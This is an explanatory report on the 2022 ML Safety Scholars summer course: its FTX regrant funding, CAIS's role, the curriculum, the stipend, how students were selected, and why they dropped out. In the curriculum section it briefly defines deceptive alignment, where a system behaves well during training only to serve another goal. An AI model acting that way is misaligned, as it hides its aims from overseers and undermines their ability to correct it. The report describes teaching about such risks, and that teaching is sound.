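# ML Safety Scholars 2022: how the program was founded, announced and filled

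## The people, the organization and the money behind the program

ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a paid, fully remote summer course in machine learning and AI safety, meant mainly for undergraduates. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, ran it once, in 2022. The students, whom the organizers called Scholars, first worked through university courses in machine learning, in which computer programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. They then took a new course on how to make such programs safe. The organizers announced MLSS on 4 May and began teaching on 20 June. The FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of a foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the course.

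*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors, divides ML safety into four problems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page describes robustness as withstanding hazards, monitoring as identifying them, alignment as steering machine-learning systems, and systemic safety as reducing the hazards of deployment. Weeks six to eight of the MLSS schedule covered the four problems in that order.

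The announcement appeared on the EA Forum and on LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. LessWrong is an older site about reasoning, where much of the writing on risks from AI appears. The organizers' dated replies to readers' comments there are the closest thing to a contemporary record of how the program began.

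### From a funding experiment to a forum post

The money for MLSS came through "regranting", in which a fund gives outside people budgets and lets them pick the grants. The FTX Future Fund opened to the public and began a trial of regranting in late February 2022, only about two months before MLSS was announced. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) put the first cohort at 21 people. In early April, the fund widened the trial to more than 100 regrantors, plus a second group who could recommend grants but had no budget of their own, according to its *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022).

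*Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) announced the course on 4 May. TW123 was the forum username of Thomas Woodside, the program's manager. That evening a reader suggested giving more notice if the program ran again the next summer. Woodside agreed, and explained that the team had seen the need for the program "only a few weeks ago" and was now trying to fill it.

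Going by his remark, the idea dates from around April, about when the regranting trial reached full size. The Future Fund's other public route to funding was an open call, which had taken applications for three weeks from 28 February. A project conceived in April had probably missed it, but regranting was still available. By 4 May the organizers were thanking the regranting program for the money, so they had secured a grant, or at least a firm promise of one, within weeks of having the idea.

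It is less clear who approached whom, and the dates fit either possibility. The organizers may have looked for a regrantor. But the FTX Future Fund also told regrantors that the best grants would probably require them to help start projects, so a regrantor may have suggested the program or pressed the organizers to enlarge it.

Teaching began 47 days after the announcement. In the *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, published on 1 November 2022, Woodside recommended releasing the application earlier because many students had already made other plans for the summer.

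### Where the Center for AI Safety came in

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. According to TIME's profile *Dan Hendrycks*, he founded the center after completing his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, that same year. So in the spring of 2022, CAIS was either a few months old or still taking shape.

The six organizers did not mention CAIS in the announcement. They credited the safety lectures and assignments to Hendrycks "at UC Berkeley" and gave Woodside's Gmail address for private questions. But six months later, Woodside opened his retrospective by describing MLSS as a program that CAIS had organized over the summer, and he called Hendrycks its CEO.

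MLSS may have begun as a project of a few people around Hendrycks, which CAIS took over as it acquired staff and a bank account. The way Woodside, who ran the program, was paid suggests this. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that often supports individuals, covered the first half of his work on MLSS, and CAIS employed him only for the second half. He was therefore probably not yet on the center's payroll when he announced the program.

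The public grant list offers only weak further support. In a copy of it, *ftx grants*, the recipient is listed as "ML Safety Scholars Program", with no mention of CAIS. But many other recipients are also listed by project name, including an essay contest on cost-benefit analysis and a set of prizes at a computer vision conference, and it is hard to tell from such entries whose account received the money.

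Lawyers for FTX, however, later traced payments to CAIS beginning in May 2022, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reported from a court filing. If the filing's dates are right, CAIS, or someone acting for it, could take donations in the month the program was announced. The organizers may have seen no reason to advertise a name that almost nobody knew. The phrase "at UC Berkeley" appeared in a list of course providers, alongside MIT and the University of Michigan, to identify whose lectures applicants would watch, not who ran the program.

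Neither the announcement nor the retrospective calls anyone the founder of MLSS, and Woodside wrote "we" when he explained how the idea arose. MLSS can safely be called a CAIS program during the summer itself. For April, we can say only that Woodside and both of the center's founders were among the people who put their names to it.

### The organizers and the teaching assistants

Woodside's part is by far the best documented. He has a computer science degree from Yale and did research on machine-learning safety at Berkeley and at CAIS, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he later held a fellowship. He wrote all of the organizers' replies under the EA Forum announcement. As project manager, he recruited the teaching assistants, assigned their grading and handled exceptions for a course of about 100 people. He estimated that this took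 at least 30 hours a week while the program was running.

Woodside wrote that he began without an explicit, well-documented policy on plagiarism, and that he had not really considered what to do about a student who tried hard and still missed a deadline. The organizers first required Scholars to pass every assignment, then let them skip two, because about six students would otherwise probably not have graduated in time. Longer preparation would have given Woodside time to write rules like these, though he did not blame the short preparation for any of this.

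Hendrycks supplied much of the content. He had produced the safety course that ended the curriculum, although Woodside noted that it was not made for MLSS and would have been released anyway. He and Woodside worked closely together to design the course materials and policies. Partway through the summer, Hendrycks suggested that Scholars read published papers, summarize them and name a real strength and weakness of each. Students overwhelmingly liked this exercise. Hendrycks was also one of seven guests who gave talks or took questions.

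Zhang, the center's other founder, appears on the announcement as "Oliver Z". His known part is small: Woodside thanked him for occasional operational support.

Little is known about the roles of the remaining three, Mantas Mazeika, Sidney Hough and Kevin Liu, beyond their names in the byline. In the announcement, TW123 and colleagues did not say who did what, and the only position they gave was Hendrycks's link to Berkeley. Woodside did not mention the three in his acknowledgements. Mazeika has a lasting connection with the center, whose research page lists him as a co-author of a paper from September 2026, but this does not show what he did for MLSS. All three may have helped to plan the course or write the announcement before the summer began, but neither document confirms this or rules it out.

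The assistants did the daily teaching. They graded assignments, answered written questions and held office hours. Woodside thanked nine of them by name in his retrospective, but probably only eight worked at any one time, since each held two office hours a week and the weekly total was sixteen. One assistant fell ill, which may explain the difference.

Woodside found the assistants through his network and through the Slack workspace of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading-group course on AI safety. He judged candidates on their experience with machine learning and ML safety and on their teaching record. He had expected good assistants to be much harder to find. On 20 May, a month before the program started, he told a prospective assistant on the forum that it was not clear whether the program would need any more.

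### The FTX regrant

The FTX Future Fund gave individual regrantors discretionary budgets, which it said in June ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. A regrantor found a project, talked to the people behind it and recommended a grant. Fund staff screened the recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund then arranged the payment. It also paid regrantors for their work, based on the number and quality of their grants.

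The award to MLSS was for up to $490,000, to let up to 100 students spend nine weeks on machine learning, deep learning and technical topics in safety. Most of the money would go on stipends if the places filled. It was a large regrant, since 110 of the 168 that the fund had made by mid-June were for less than $50,000, and only 11 reached $500,000. A regrantor with the smallest budget could not have covered it alone, so someone with a larger budget probably recommended it. The exact date of the award is uncertain, because *ftx grants* dates every entry 27 July 2022.

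The FTX Future Fund wanted regrantors to start new projects and bring in new people, and it was less likely to approve money for organizations that EA donors already routinely supported. MLSS fit these aims because it was a new summer school for undergraduates. In June the fund listed MLSS among the grants of its size that it had found exciting.

This approval is limited evidence that the plan was good. The FTX Future Fund screened it for harm in about three days and largely left the regrantor to judge whether a nine-week course was the best use of half a million dollars. But the fund estimated that about 80% of the money regranted so far had gone to things it would probably have been happy to fund without deferring so much to the regrantor's judgment. That estimate covers all the regrants, and the fund did not report a separate assessment of MLSS.

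Nobody has publicly identified the regrantor. When asked in 2022, the FTX Future Fund said it had no plans for the time being to release regrantors' names. The policy is still disputed. In November 2026, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) invited LessWrong readers to list the errors of that period. Austin Chen of Manifund, which runs a regranting program with public names, replied that he respected the secrecy's aim of not distorting relations within the community, but thought that it "maybe didn't really work". Young had heard of groups of friends who performed for regrantors anyway, and wanted stricter reporting of conflicts of interest. Neither of them mentioned MLSS. Because the regrantor behind the MLSS grant is unnamed, outsiders cannot check whether that person had any tie to the recipients, and have to rely on the fund's own screening.

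### After the collapse of FTX

The Scholars finished in August 2022. On 1 November, Woodside published his retrospective, in which he thanked the Future Fund for supporting the program. FTX filed for bankruptcy ten days later, on 11 November (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*).

FTX's new management then tried to recover money the company had given away, including its payments to CAIS. On 25 October 2023, FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy court for a subpoena against the center. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) put the transfers at no less than $6.5 million, all in 2022. FTX told the court that CAIS had refused to account for the payments voluntarily, that a phone call in August and emails in early October had not resolved the dispute, and that CAIS had not answered a formal request on 10 October.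 This is only FTX's account. PYMNTS asked the center for comment but had not received any when it published.

Neither news report breaks the $6.5 million down by project. If it includes the MLSS grant, that grant is at most about 7.5% of the total, so FTX's support for the center went well beyond one summer course. It is unclear how far the center depended on FTX. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit filings, lists CAIS's total revenue for 2022 as $6.66 million, which is close to FTX's figure. But it also lists a $5.16 million grant to CAIS from the Good Ventures Foundation. If that grant belongs to the same year, the revenue total is too small to include both sums in full.

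Another charity, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, an umbrella organization for EA projects, agreed to return more than $22.5 million. According to the bankruptcy examiner's report, quoted in the forum post *FTX Examiner Report*, more than 50 nonprofits returned a total of about $70 million without litigation. FTX's lawyers started with the largest donations and concluded that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it would recover.

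MLSS did not run again. On 1 May 2023, Woodside confirmed to a reader who had asked that there would be no edition that year. He gave no reason, though the loss of the program's only known funder is an obvious candidate.

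## What the announcement offered: aims, nine-week remote format and stipend

The organizers wanted to prepare undergraduates for empirical AI safety research, which means running experiments on working systems. TW123 and colleagues argued that much safety research studies existing machine-learning systems, so newcomers have to learn how those systems work before they can contribute. Many students learn this in university courses, but others might want to learn it on their own because they have a free summer or their university offers the course at a bad time.

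The organizers also wrote that they did not think any university was devoting several weeks to AI safety. If "AI safety" means the technical subject, they were about right. Columbia University ran a class from January to April 2018 with sessions on national security and autonomous weapons, but these topics belong at least as much to law and policy as to engineering. At the University of Utah, Brown's three-credit course *Human-AI Alignment* (2022), on getting AI systems to do what people actually want, began only that fall. *About This Course*, the web page of an alignment course from winter 2024, says its lecturer believed it was only the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university, and that all but one of the others were less than six months old. This is one person's count, but it suggests that a student looking for such a course in May 2022 would have found almost none.

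Grants for independent study were already available from the Long-Term Future Fund and others, but grantees had to plan their own studies and find their own help. MLSS would provide a curriculum and teaching assistants along with a stipend. Woodside later added that many students find applying for a grant intimidating, and that funders who cannot monitor a student closely may hesitate to support one with no track record.

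MLSS was for students with less preparation than other training in the field expected. A week before the MLSS announcement, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) had invited applications from people with technical research experience who had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals.

### What the program could add to free material

Anyone could have taken most of the course without applying. The machine-learning and deep-learning lectures were already public, and the organizers said the safety lectures soon would be. They presented the program as a way to make learning easier, with a Slack workspace, office hours for Scholars who got stuck, and set "work hours" for studying together. The program would also set deadlines and pay a stipend to those who finished.

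Most graduates went to office hours and found them useful, though Woodside learned that some students had never heard the term "office hours." He was less happy with the discussion sections. The program held three a week, each an hour long, and Scholars had to attend at least one. There were too few assistants to lead every small group, so the assistants moved between breakout rooms, where some students found that nobody else had a camera on or would talk. Some Scholars studied together a good deal, but the organizers held only one social event, at the start.

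In the survey graduates filled out at the end, 78% reported spending more than 20 hours a week on the course and 47% more than 30. This is the best sign that the structure kept people working, since few people keep that up alone for a whole summer. But the survey covered only students who finished, and nobody followed a similar group through the same lectures without the program, so it is hard to say how much the structure added.

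MLSS was also meant to be easier to put on a résumé than "self-study". When a reader asked in May about a reference letter from a professor, Woodside replied that students could list the program but would get no letter, because the lectures were recordings and none of the assistants were professors.

### The planned nine weeks

The announced timetable ran from Monday 20 June to Friday 19 August.

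| Weeks | Subject | Source of lectures and assignments | Work due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (20 June–1 July) | Machine learning | MIT | All assignments in week 3 |
| 3–5 (4–22 July) | Deep learning | University of Michigan, New York University (NYU), Hugging Face | One assignment each in weeks 4, 5 and 6 |
| 6–8 (25 July–12 August) | ML safety | Dan Hendrycks | Project proposal in week 7, all assignments in week 8 |
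| 9 (15–19 August) | Final project | Scholars' own work | Project |

The first two weeks covered the older and simpler methods. A perceptron is an algorithm that learns to separate two classes of examples with a straight line, moving the line whenever it misclassifies an example. Features are the measurable properties that represent each example, such as how often a word appears in an email. Margin maximization means choosing the line that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The organizers grouped it with logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an example belongs to a class, and gradient descent, which reduces a model's error by adjusting its settings in small steps. Regression predicts a quantity, such as a price.

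Deep learning uses neural networks, which are layers of simple calculations whose settings the computer learns from data. Week three covered image classification, or deciding what a picture shows, first with linear classifiers, which draw straight boundaries between classes, and then with neural networks. It also covered optimization, the search for the settings that give the smallest error. Week four covered backpropagation, which calculates how much each setting contributed to an error; convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect the same small patterns all over an image; and the hardware, software and practical side of training.

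Week five was mostly about natural-language processing (NLP), the use of computers to handle human language. It covered recurrent networks (RNNs), which read a text one piece at a time and keep a running summary, and attention, which lets a model weigh each part of a text against the others. Scholars would also follow a tutorial by Hugging Face, a company that distributes trained models, and get an overview of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

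Hendrycks's part began with risk management, including accident models, which are general accounts of how things go wrong. The organizers of a later run explained in *Skill up in ML for AI safety* that this opening unit applies ideas from hazard analysis to machine-learning systems. The announcement then gave an example for each of the four problems of ML safety:

- Robustness: optimization pressure, the strain on an imperfect measure of success when a system pushes hard to score well on it.
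- Monitoring: emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow.
- Alignment: honesty, or whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true.
- Systemic safety: improved epistemics, which here means using machine learning to help people and institutions judge things accurately.

Week eight also covered existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. The example was deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal.

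### How the plan changed

The organizers changed the timetable as they went. In early May, a reader asked whether students who already knew machine learning could skip the first two weeks, and Woodside said he would consider it if enough people wanted to. *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, the curriculum Scholars actually used, offered such students an advanced track from a PhD-level course at Carnegie Mellon University. The track covered unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labeled answers, and kernel machines, which draw curved boundaries by measuring how similar examples are. The organizers warned that it was extremely fast and advised anyone in doubt to take the standard track.

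The organizers also introduced AI risk much earlier than in the announced timetable, which had no safety material before week six. In the working curriculum, Scholars discussed a documentary about AI in week one (the organizers added $4 to every stipend to pay for it) and a long report by Joseph Carlsmith on power-seeking AI in week five. This made sense for a program that hoped to motivate students as well as teach them. Of the 63 graduates, 44 said that MLSS had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. Woodside later thought he should have assigned more arguments against the case for AI risk, so the shift in opinion may partly reflect a one-sided reading list.

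The main problem was the deep-learning weeks, which Woodside concluded went too fast. He also concluded that students got less out of the machine-learning weeks before them, and he recommended dropping that part and giving the time to deep learning. Beginners might lose less from this than it seems, because the Michigan course starts with linear classifiers and optimization, which the MIT material also covers. Nearly half of the graduates had already taken an online machine-learning course, which may be another reason they found the first two weeks less useful.

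The overrun left less time for the safety course. Woodside estimated that students spent about two weeks on it instead of the intended three. The announced timetable had little room for delay because the last deep-learning assignment was due in the first week of safety. The organizers eventually made that assignment optional and asked for lecture notes instead. The final project also grew from one week to two, so the program lasted ten weeks.

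### Pace and remote format

Each week would cover about three weeks of university lectures, so the eight weeks of teaching would cover roughly 24 weeks of lectures, or most of an academic year. The organizers expected the program to take 30 to 40 hours a week, and Woodside confirmed to a reader that this included assignments.

Scholars could do most of the work at any hour. Woodside told a reader outside the United States that only a few hours a week would be live, with sessions at different times for different time zones. The assistants later scheduled their office hours roughly in proportion to the number of students in each region, so most were during the day in the Americas. In the survey, students based in Asia were the least likely to report working more than 30 hours a week. The timing of office hours may have contributed, but Woodside tested many such relationships and found only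 a few statistically significant ones, so this one could easily be chance.

The *Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application* asked whether applicants were available every week and cautioned that online teaching might not suit everyone. Woodside was willing to admit a student who had exams in the first week, but said there would be no extensions for such absences and the student would have to catch up.

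The flexible timetable also made it easy to fall behind. Woodside usually set deadlines for the Monday a week after the material's week had ended, as a university course might. University students who put off homework still have to go to class, but many Scholars put off the lectures too and began the work for week five in week six. He extended deadlines for everyone several times and canceled one assignment. For a future course, he recommended frequent, smaller deadlines right after the material they covered.

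### The stipend and what it cost

Scholars would receive $4,500 on completing the program. On 5 May, the day after the announcement, the organizers added that anyone with a conflict in the last week could skip the final project and receive $4,000.

The full stipend was $500 a week for nine weeks, or between $12.50 and $16.67 an hour for a week of 30 to 40 hours. The actual rate varied more, since a Scholar who worked 20 hours a week earned $25 an hour, and those who did the project got no extra pay for the tenth week.

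Woodside gave two reasons for this amount. It was close to what undergraduates often got for summer research, including earlier interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. He also wanted to keep it fairly low because a generous stipend might have drawn in students who could already do research, and he thought they should usually be doing that instead of MLSS.

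The comparison with research posts is fair, though MLSS was at the lower end. The US National Science Foundation's *Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU)* (2019) told universities to expect stipends of about $600 a week, with housing, meals and travel as separate costs. Iowa State University's *2022 ISU Math REU* paid $575 a week and also provided a private room and some meals. MLSS covered neither room nor meals, although a remote student could live at home. CHAI had raised its pay by late 2023, when it offered remote interns $3,500 a month, or about $800 a week, according to *CHAI internship applications are open*. Woodside wrote that he might set the MLSS stipend higher another time, but probably not by much.

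One hundred full stipends would have cost $450,000 of the $490,000 regrant, leaving $40,000 for the assistants and everything else. This was possible partly because Woodside was paid from other sources.

The stipends actually cost less, between $252,000 and $283,500 depending on how many graduates completed the project, because only 63 students graduated. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a set of models built for CAIS in 2023, put the program's budget at $330,000, of which all but about $5,000 went to costs that rise with the number of students. The modelers described most of their assumptions as first guesses, but the budget figure fits the number of graduates reasonably well.

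### Did the money help?

Most graduates told the organizers they would not have taken part without the stipend, and 78% thought the amount was about right. Five said they had come mainly for the money. Woodside considered this a minor drawback, given that the stipend enabled more than 30 motivated graduates to do the program who otherwise could not have.

The survey only partly supports him. Every graduate answered, because the organizers required it before paying them, but none of the students who left took part. Anyone who found $4,500 too little to live on was more likely to have left early or never applied. The question about the stipend also doesn't separate students who could not afford an unpaid summer from those who could have but would have taken a paid job instead. Both groups would say that they would not have come without the money, though the organizers were mainly trying to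 help the first.

Paying on completion may have been hard on the students with the least money. To avoid hardship, NSF encouraged universities to pay stipends at regular intervals rather than in a lump sum at the end of the summer. The MLSS organizers held the money back so they could check that students had done the work. Woodside wrote of "final stipends", so some money may have gone out earlier, but he did not describe any installments.

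The stipend also gave students a reason to cheat. The organizers suspected 19 of plagiarism, nearly a fifth of those admitted. At least two seemed to have enrolled with no interest in the subject, intending to copy every assignment. The organizers expelled them without pay, and Woodside presumed they would not have come without the stipend. He thought the money had probably increased plagiarism in general, but that the good students it brought in easily outweighed this.

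Pay was probably not the only cause of the plagiarism, or even the main one. Woodside noticed that struggling students plagiarized more, and he blamed his early reluctance to grant extensions and the lack of a clear policy. The payment rule may have made these problems worse. If there were no installments, a Scholar who failed one assignment late in the summer could lose the whole $4,500, at least until the organizers let students skip two. Paying in stages would have lowered the stakes of each deadline while keeping the stipend.

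## Who could apply and how students were chosen

MLSS was open to anyone who would be an undergraduate after the program ended. TW123 and colleagues said this included people who had just finished high school, or were about to, and would soon start university. Taken literally, the rule excluded students completing their degrees that spring.

Applicants needed to know differential calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. A high-school course such as AP Statistics was enough to meet the statistics option. Those who had studied only one of the two might have to learn parts of the other during the program. Scholars would write their code in Python, which the lectures did not teach, so applicants had to know it already or be able to learn it quickly. They did not need to know any machine learning.

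Beyond this minimum, the organizers "highly" recommended in *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* that students with no linear algebra learn some before the program, and added that multivariable calculus would help. Readers had asked for this sort of advice on the EA Forum and under the copy of the announcement that TW123 and colleagues posted on LessWrong. The guide was available by 24 May, a week before applications closed and four weeks before teaching began, which left little time to learn linear algebra from scratch.

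Two days after the MLSS announcement, Buck and Nadeau (2022), in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, invited applications to a more advanced three- or four-week course at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They wanted strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, and expected half of the roughly 40 participants to be professionals. The bootcamp overlapped with the last week of MLSS, and Buck and Nadeau told readers they could skip that week and do both. The MLSS organizers had made that week optional the day before, so the bootcamp was probably one of their reasons.

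### Exceptions for people with degrees

A few hours after the announcement appeared, a first-year graduate student asked whether he could take part. Woodside encouraged him to apply, saying that undergraduates had priority but the organizers might also admit graduate students, depending on the number and strength of undergraduate applicants. On 13 May another reader asked about recent graduates working for companies. Woodside said the organizers might consider them too, but the program was not really for them.

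The organizers made exceptions. About 15% of those who finished MLSS, or roughly nine people, had already completed an undergraduate degree by fall 2022, according to Woodside. More than 450 people applied for about 100 places, so the organizers probably had enough undergraduate applicants to fill the program. They seem to have chosen a few strong older applicants over some undergraduates.

Of the students who finished, 18% were in their first year of university that fall. Nearly all of them must have applied before starting university, except perhaps a few in countries such as Australia, where the academic year starts early in the calendar year. Second-year students were the largest group, at 32%. First- and second-year students were significantly more likely than older ones to say that MLSS had made them think they were a good fit for ML safety research. This gives some support for recruiting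 students early, though the difference could be due to chance.

### From advertisement to decision

The organizers advertised on the EA Forum and LessWrong, through EA groups, and through EA Virtual Programs, which runs online introductory courses on effective altruism. Some applicants did not seem to follow any of these closely, so Woodside thought word of mouth had also played a significant part.

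Applicants filled in an online form, the *Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application*. They gave their university and year of study for the coming academic year, uploaded a résumé, and reported their grades and the highest grade average possible at their university. Knowing the maximum helps when comparing grades from countries with different grading scales. Applicants also gave their time zone and said whether they were available in every week of the program.

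The form had three checklists. One covered the prerequisites, with extra boxes for multivariable calculus and more advanced mathematics. Another covered AI safety: three popular books (*Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem*), AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, ten or more papers, and research that did not involve machine learning. The last covered experience with machine learning from an online course, a university course, an industry job or a research job.

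Applicants then explained in their own words why they wanted to take part, what online classes had been like for them, and what involvement, "if any", they had had in effective altruism. They also had to say whether they would be at least 18 on 19 June, the day before the program began. The organizers said they needed to know this for legal reasons, but did not say whether they would turn away a 17-year-old. This mattered because some people are still 17 when they finish high school in the spring.

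Admission was rolling, so the organizers could decide on an application before the deadline of 31 May. Applicants who needed an early answer could explain why and give a date. The organizers promised all decisions by 7 June, 13 days before the first lectures.

The application form did not send a confirmation email, and several people asked on the forum whether their applications had arrived. On 6 June, Woodside told one of them that the team was still working on decisions and would send the rest the next day. A week later, the same person wrote that they did not seem to have got in and asked how to follow the course anyway. Woodside pointed them to the public curriculum.

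### How many places there were

On 17 May, a reader asked how many places were available. Woodside replied that he could not give a good figure because it depended on how many teaching assistants the organizers could recruit, the "yield rate" (the share of people offered a place who accept it) and other things. The organizers had to estimate the yield to decide how many offers to make, but the program was new, so they had no past rate to use.

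The regrant was meant to support up to 100 students, which set a rough ceiling. Below that, the assistants' workload probably limited the number of students. Eight assistants worked at a time, each grading work and answering questions for about 13 Scholars.

The organizers received over 450 applications and admitted just over 100 students, a little over a fifth. The 63 students who graduated and the 41 who dropped out total 104, so if Woodside was counting offers when he wrote "admitted", almost everyone who got one must have accepted. If he was counting only students who took up their places, the organizers made more offers and the admission rate was somewhat higher.

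### What the organizers looked for

Woodside linked to the form in his retrospective but withheld details of how the organizers judged it, to keep future applicants from gaming the process. This was reasonable in November 2022, when he still expected to improve the program for another cohort. Secrecy became less important once CAIS dropped MLSS, which *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* described as discontinued in July 2023.

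When the organizers analyzed the applications, they recorded several factors precisely enough for Woodside to use later in a statistical model, so they did more than simply mark each application as accepted or rejected. They also admitted what he called a "small group" of students with no background in EA, so involvement in EA was not a requirement.

A connection to EA may still have been an advantage. The organizers asked about it, and most of the people they admitted had one. But they had advertised almost entirely through EA channels and LessWrong. If 90% of the applicants had some connection to EA, a lottery would have produced a class in which about 90% did. Without figures for the applicants, it is impossible to tell whether the organizers favored such people or heard from few others. The lack of figures also makes it hard to know how much grades, advanced mathematics or the written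 answers counted.

### The graduates' backgrounds

Next to both the AI safety checklist and the machine-learning checklist, the organizers wrote: "We don't expect you to have any at all!" Most of the students who finished had quite a lot, as Woodside reported:

| Background before MLSS | Share of graduates |
|---|---|
| Some contact with EA or AI safety | 90% |
| Had read a book on AI safety | 66% |
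| Had taken an online machine-learning course | 48% |
| Had taken a university course in machine learning or deep learning | 34% |
| Had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar group | 29% |
| Had done machine learning in a job | 26% |

Only about six of the 63 graduates were new to both EA and AI safety. MLSS reached people who had never studied machine learning, but it mostly taught technical skills to students who already cared about AI risk, rather than introducing newcomers to the subject.

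These figures describe graduates, and the applicants or the 41 dropouts could have been different. The dropouts were probably fairly similar in some respects, because Woodside found no significant link between leaving and having taken an online machine-learning course or a safety reading group. So the graduates' experience is more likely to reflect who applied and who got in than who stayed through the summer. The organizers may still have been sincere when they reassured applicants that experience was unnecessary, since experienced people could apply anyway.

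The graduates came from 40 universities and 14 countries, and about half were from the United States. Georgia Tech had the most, with six, followed by Berkeley with five. Word of mouth or an active student group could explain these clusters, but so could the two universities' large size and strong computer science departments.

### Why students left

About 40% of the students dropped out. They could give more than one reason, and Woodside counted them as follows:

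| Reason | Students |
|---|---|
| Personal, family or health problems | 13 |
| Wanted to spend the time on other things | 12 |
| Harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Had plagiarized | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or got in touch | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confused by what staff had told them | 2 |
| Unspecified | 6 |

Better judgments of ability would not have prevented most of this, since selectors cannot predict from an application who will fall ill in July. Dropout from graduate school follows a similar pattern. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (Bridgeman and Cline, 2022) cites a US government survey in which the eight most common reasons for leaving included family changes, money and other career interests, but not a lack of reasoning skills.

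Applicants had to tick a box to confirm they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week throughout the program. Many later told Woodside they had assumed this was an exaggeration. He thought that being more explicit about the time commitment would have prevented much of the attrition.

The skeptics were partly right, though, since more than half of the graduates reported spending 30 hours a week or less. The students who left may have been those who needed 40 hours. The stated range was probably accurate as an average for the whole class, but it didn't help individual applicants much, because they couldn't know whether they would be fast or slow.

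### Why more women left

Women were much more likely to drop out. Woodside estimated that the odds of leaving (the number who left divided by the number who stayed) were 5.5 times as high for women, with an 80% interval of 2.6 to 12. The usual 95% interval would be wider, from about 1.7 to 18. The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain.

Woodside's percentages for women's reasons fit a group of 30 women, and about 12 of the graduates were women, so about 18 of 30 women left, compared with about 23 of the other 74 students. These counts give an odds ratio of about 3.3. Woodside's figure is higher, probably because his model also accounted for other factors. Both figures are approximate, partly because the organizers had no self-reported gender for students who left and had to guess.

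Women cited personal, family or health reasons more often than men (20% versus 9%), and the organizers caught a larger share of women plagiarizing (17% versus 5%). However, 17% of a group of 30 is only five people.

Woodside mostly blamed the way he ran the program. He had been fairly accommodating to people who asked for extensions for personal reasons, but he had not made this clear or offered extensions to students who needed them. He regretted not spending more time following up with students who fell behind, "especially women". If he was right, choosing different women would not have helped much. Some of the students who left suggested a track with a lower workload for people with other commitments, and that might have helped.

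### Why the applications did not predict grades

Woodside also tested whether anything known about the graduates beforehand predicted their grades. He found no significant effect from previous online machine-learning courses, multivariable calculus, advanced mathematics, safety reading groups, gender, being from the United States, or the undisclosed factors from the applications.

The organizers' choices may still have been better than random, because selection can hide a real link between the selection criteria and later performance. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. If a basketball team takes only very tall players, height may have little to do with who scores most on that team, even though it matters a great deal in the general population.

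Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated this for physics graduate schools. He gave each imaginary student a score on the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and an amount of research experience. Performance depended equally on both, and chance accounted for half of the variation. Among all students, the correlation between test score and performance was 0.50. When he admitted only the 23% with the best combination of score and experience, almost exactly the MLSS admission rate, the correlation among those admitted was 0.22.

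This happens partly because admitted students are more alike than applicants as a whole, and partly because strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Someone with a poor test score gets in only with a lot of research experience, so admitted low scorers do better than low scorers in general. The effect is larger when a committee overrates one criterion. When Small gave the test twice the weight of experience in a simple points system, the correlation between test scores and performance among admitted students fell to 0.03.

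MLSS had further problems of this kind. Woodside analyzed grades only for students who finished, which left out anyone who struggled and quit. Students could also resubmit failed assignments, and nearly always passed, which probably brought the grades closer together. With only 63 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level, so a true correlation of 0.22 would be missed more often than not.

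A weak correlation can still matter in practice. Bridgeman and Cline studied two highly selective chemistry PhD programs, where the correlation between scores on the GRE's mathematics section and dropping out was only -0.18. Yet 30% of the students in the lowest-scoring quarter left, compared with 14% in the highest. Bridgeman works for the company that makes the GRE and so has an interest in the result. But the two also reported that the scores did not significantly predict dropout in engineering programs, where most students scored close to the maximum.

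So the grades do not show whether the organizers chose well. To find out, they would have had to admit some applicants at random, or give rejected applicants the same assignments and compare the results. Neither would have been easy with a month to fill the course.

### The changes Woodside proposed

Woodside's clearest criticism of the selection was about programming. Some students plainly lacked the background for the course, and he wanted future applicants to show more clearly that they were comfortable writing a relatively large amount of code. The 2022 prerequisites checklist had a single box for programming, which someone could honestly tick after one introductory class. Redwood's bootcamp had a stricter process, with online tests followed by a conversation with an organizer. That would have been a lot of work for 450 applications, but a short, automatically marked coding exercise would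 have caught the worst mismatches.

Woodside also wanted a blunter warning about the workload. He planned to tell applicants on the new form that many people the year before had thought the 30 to 40 hours was an exaggeration, then found it was true. He also wanted to warn them that they should expect to find the course hard, since all the students were very strong. These warnings might put off some capable people who lack confidence, a risk Woodside did not discuss. Publishing the range of hours that graduates reported would have been more informative and perhaps less frightening.

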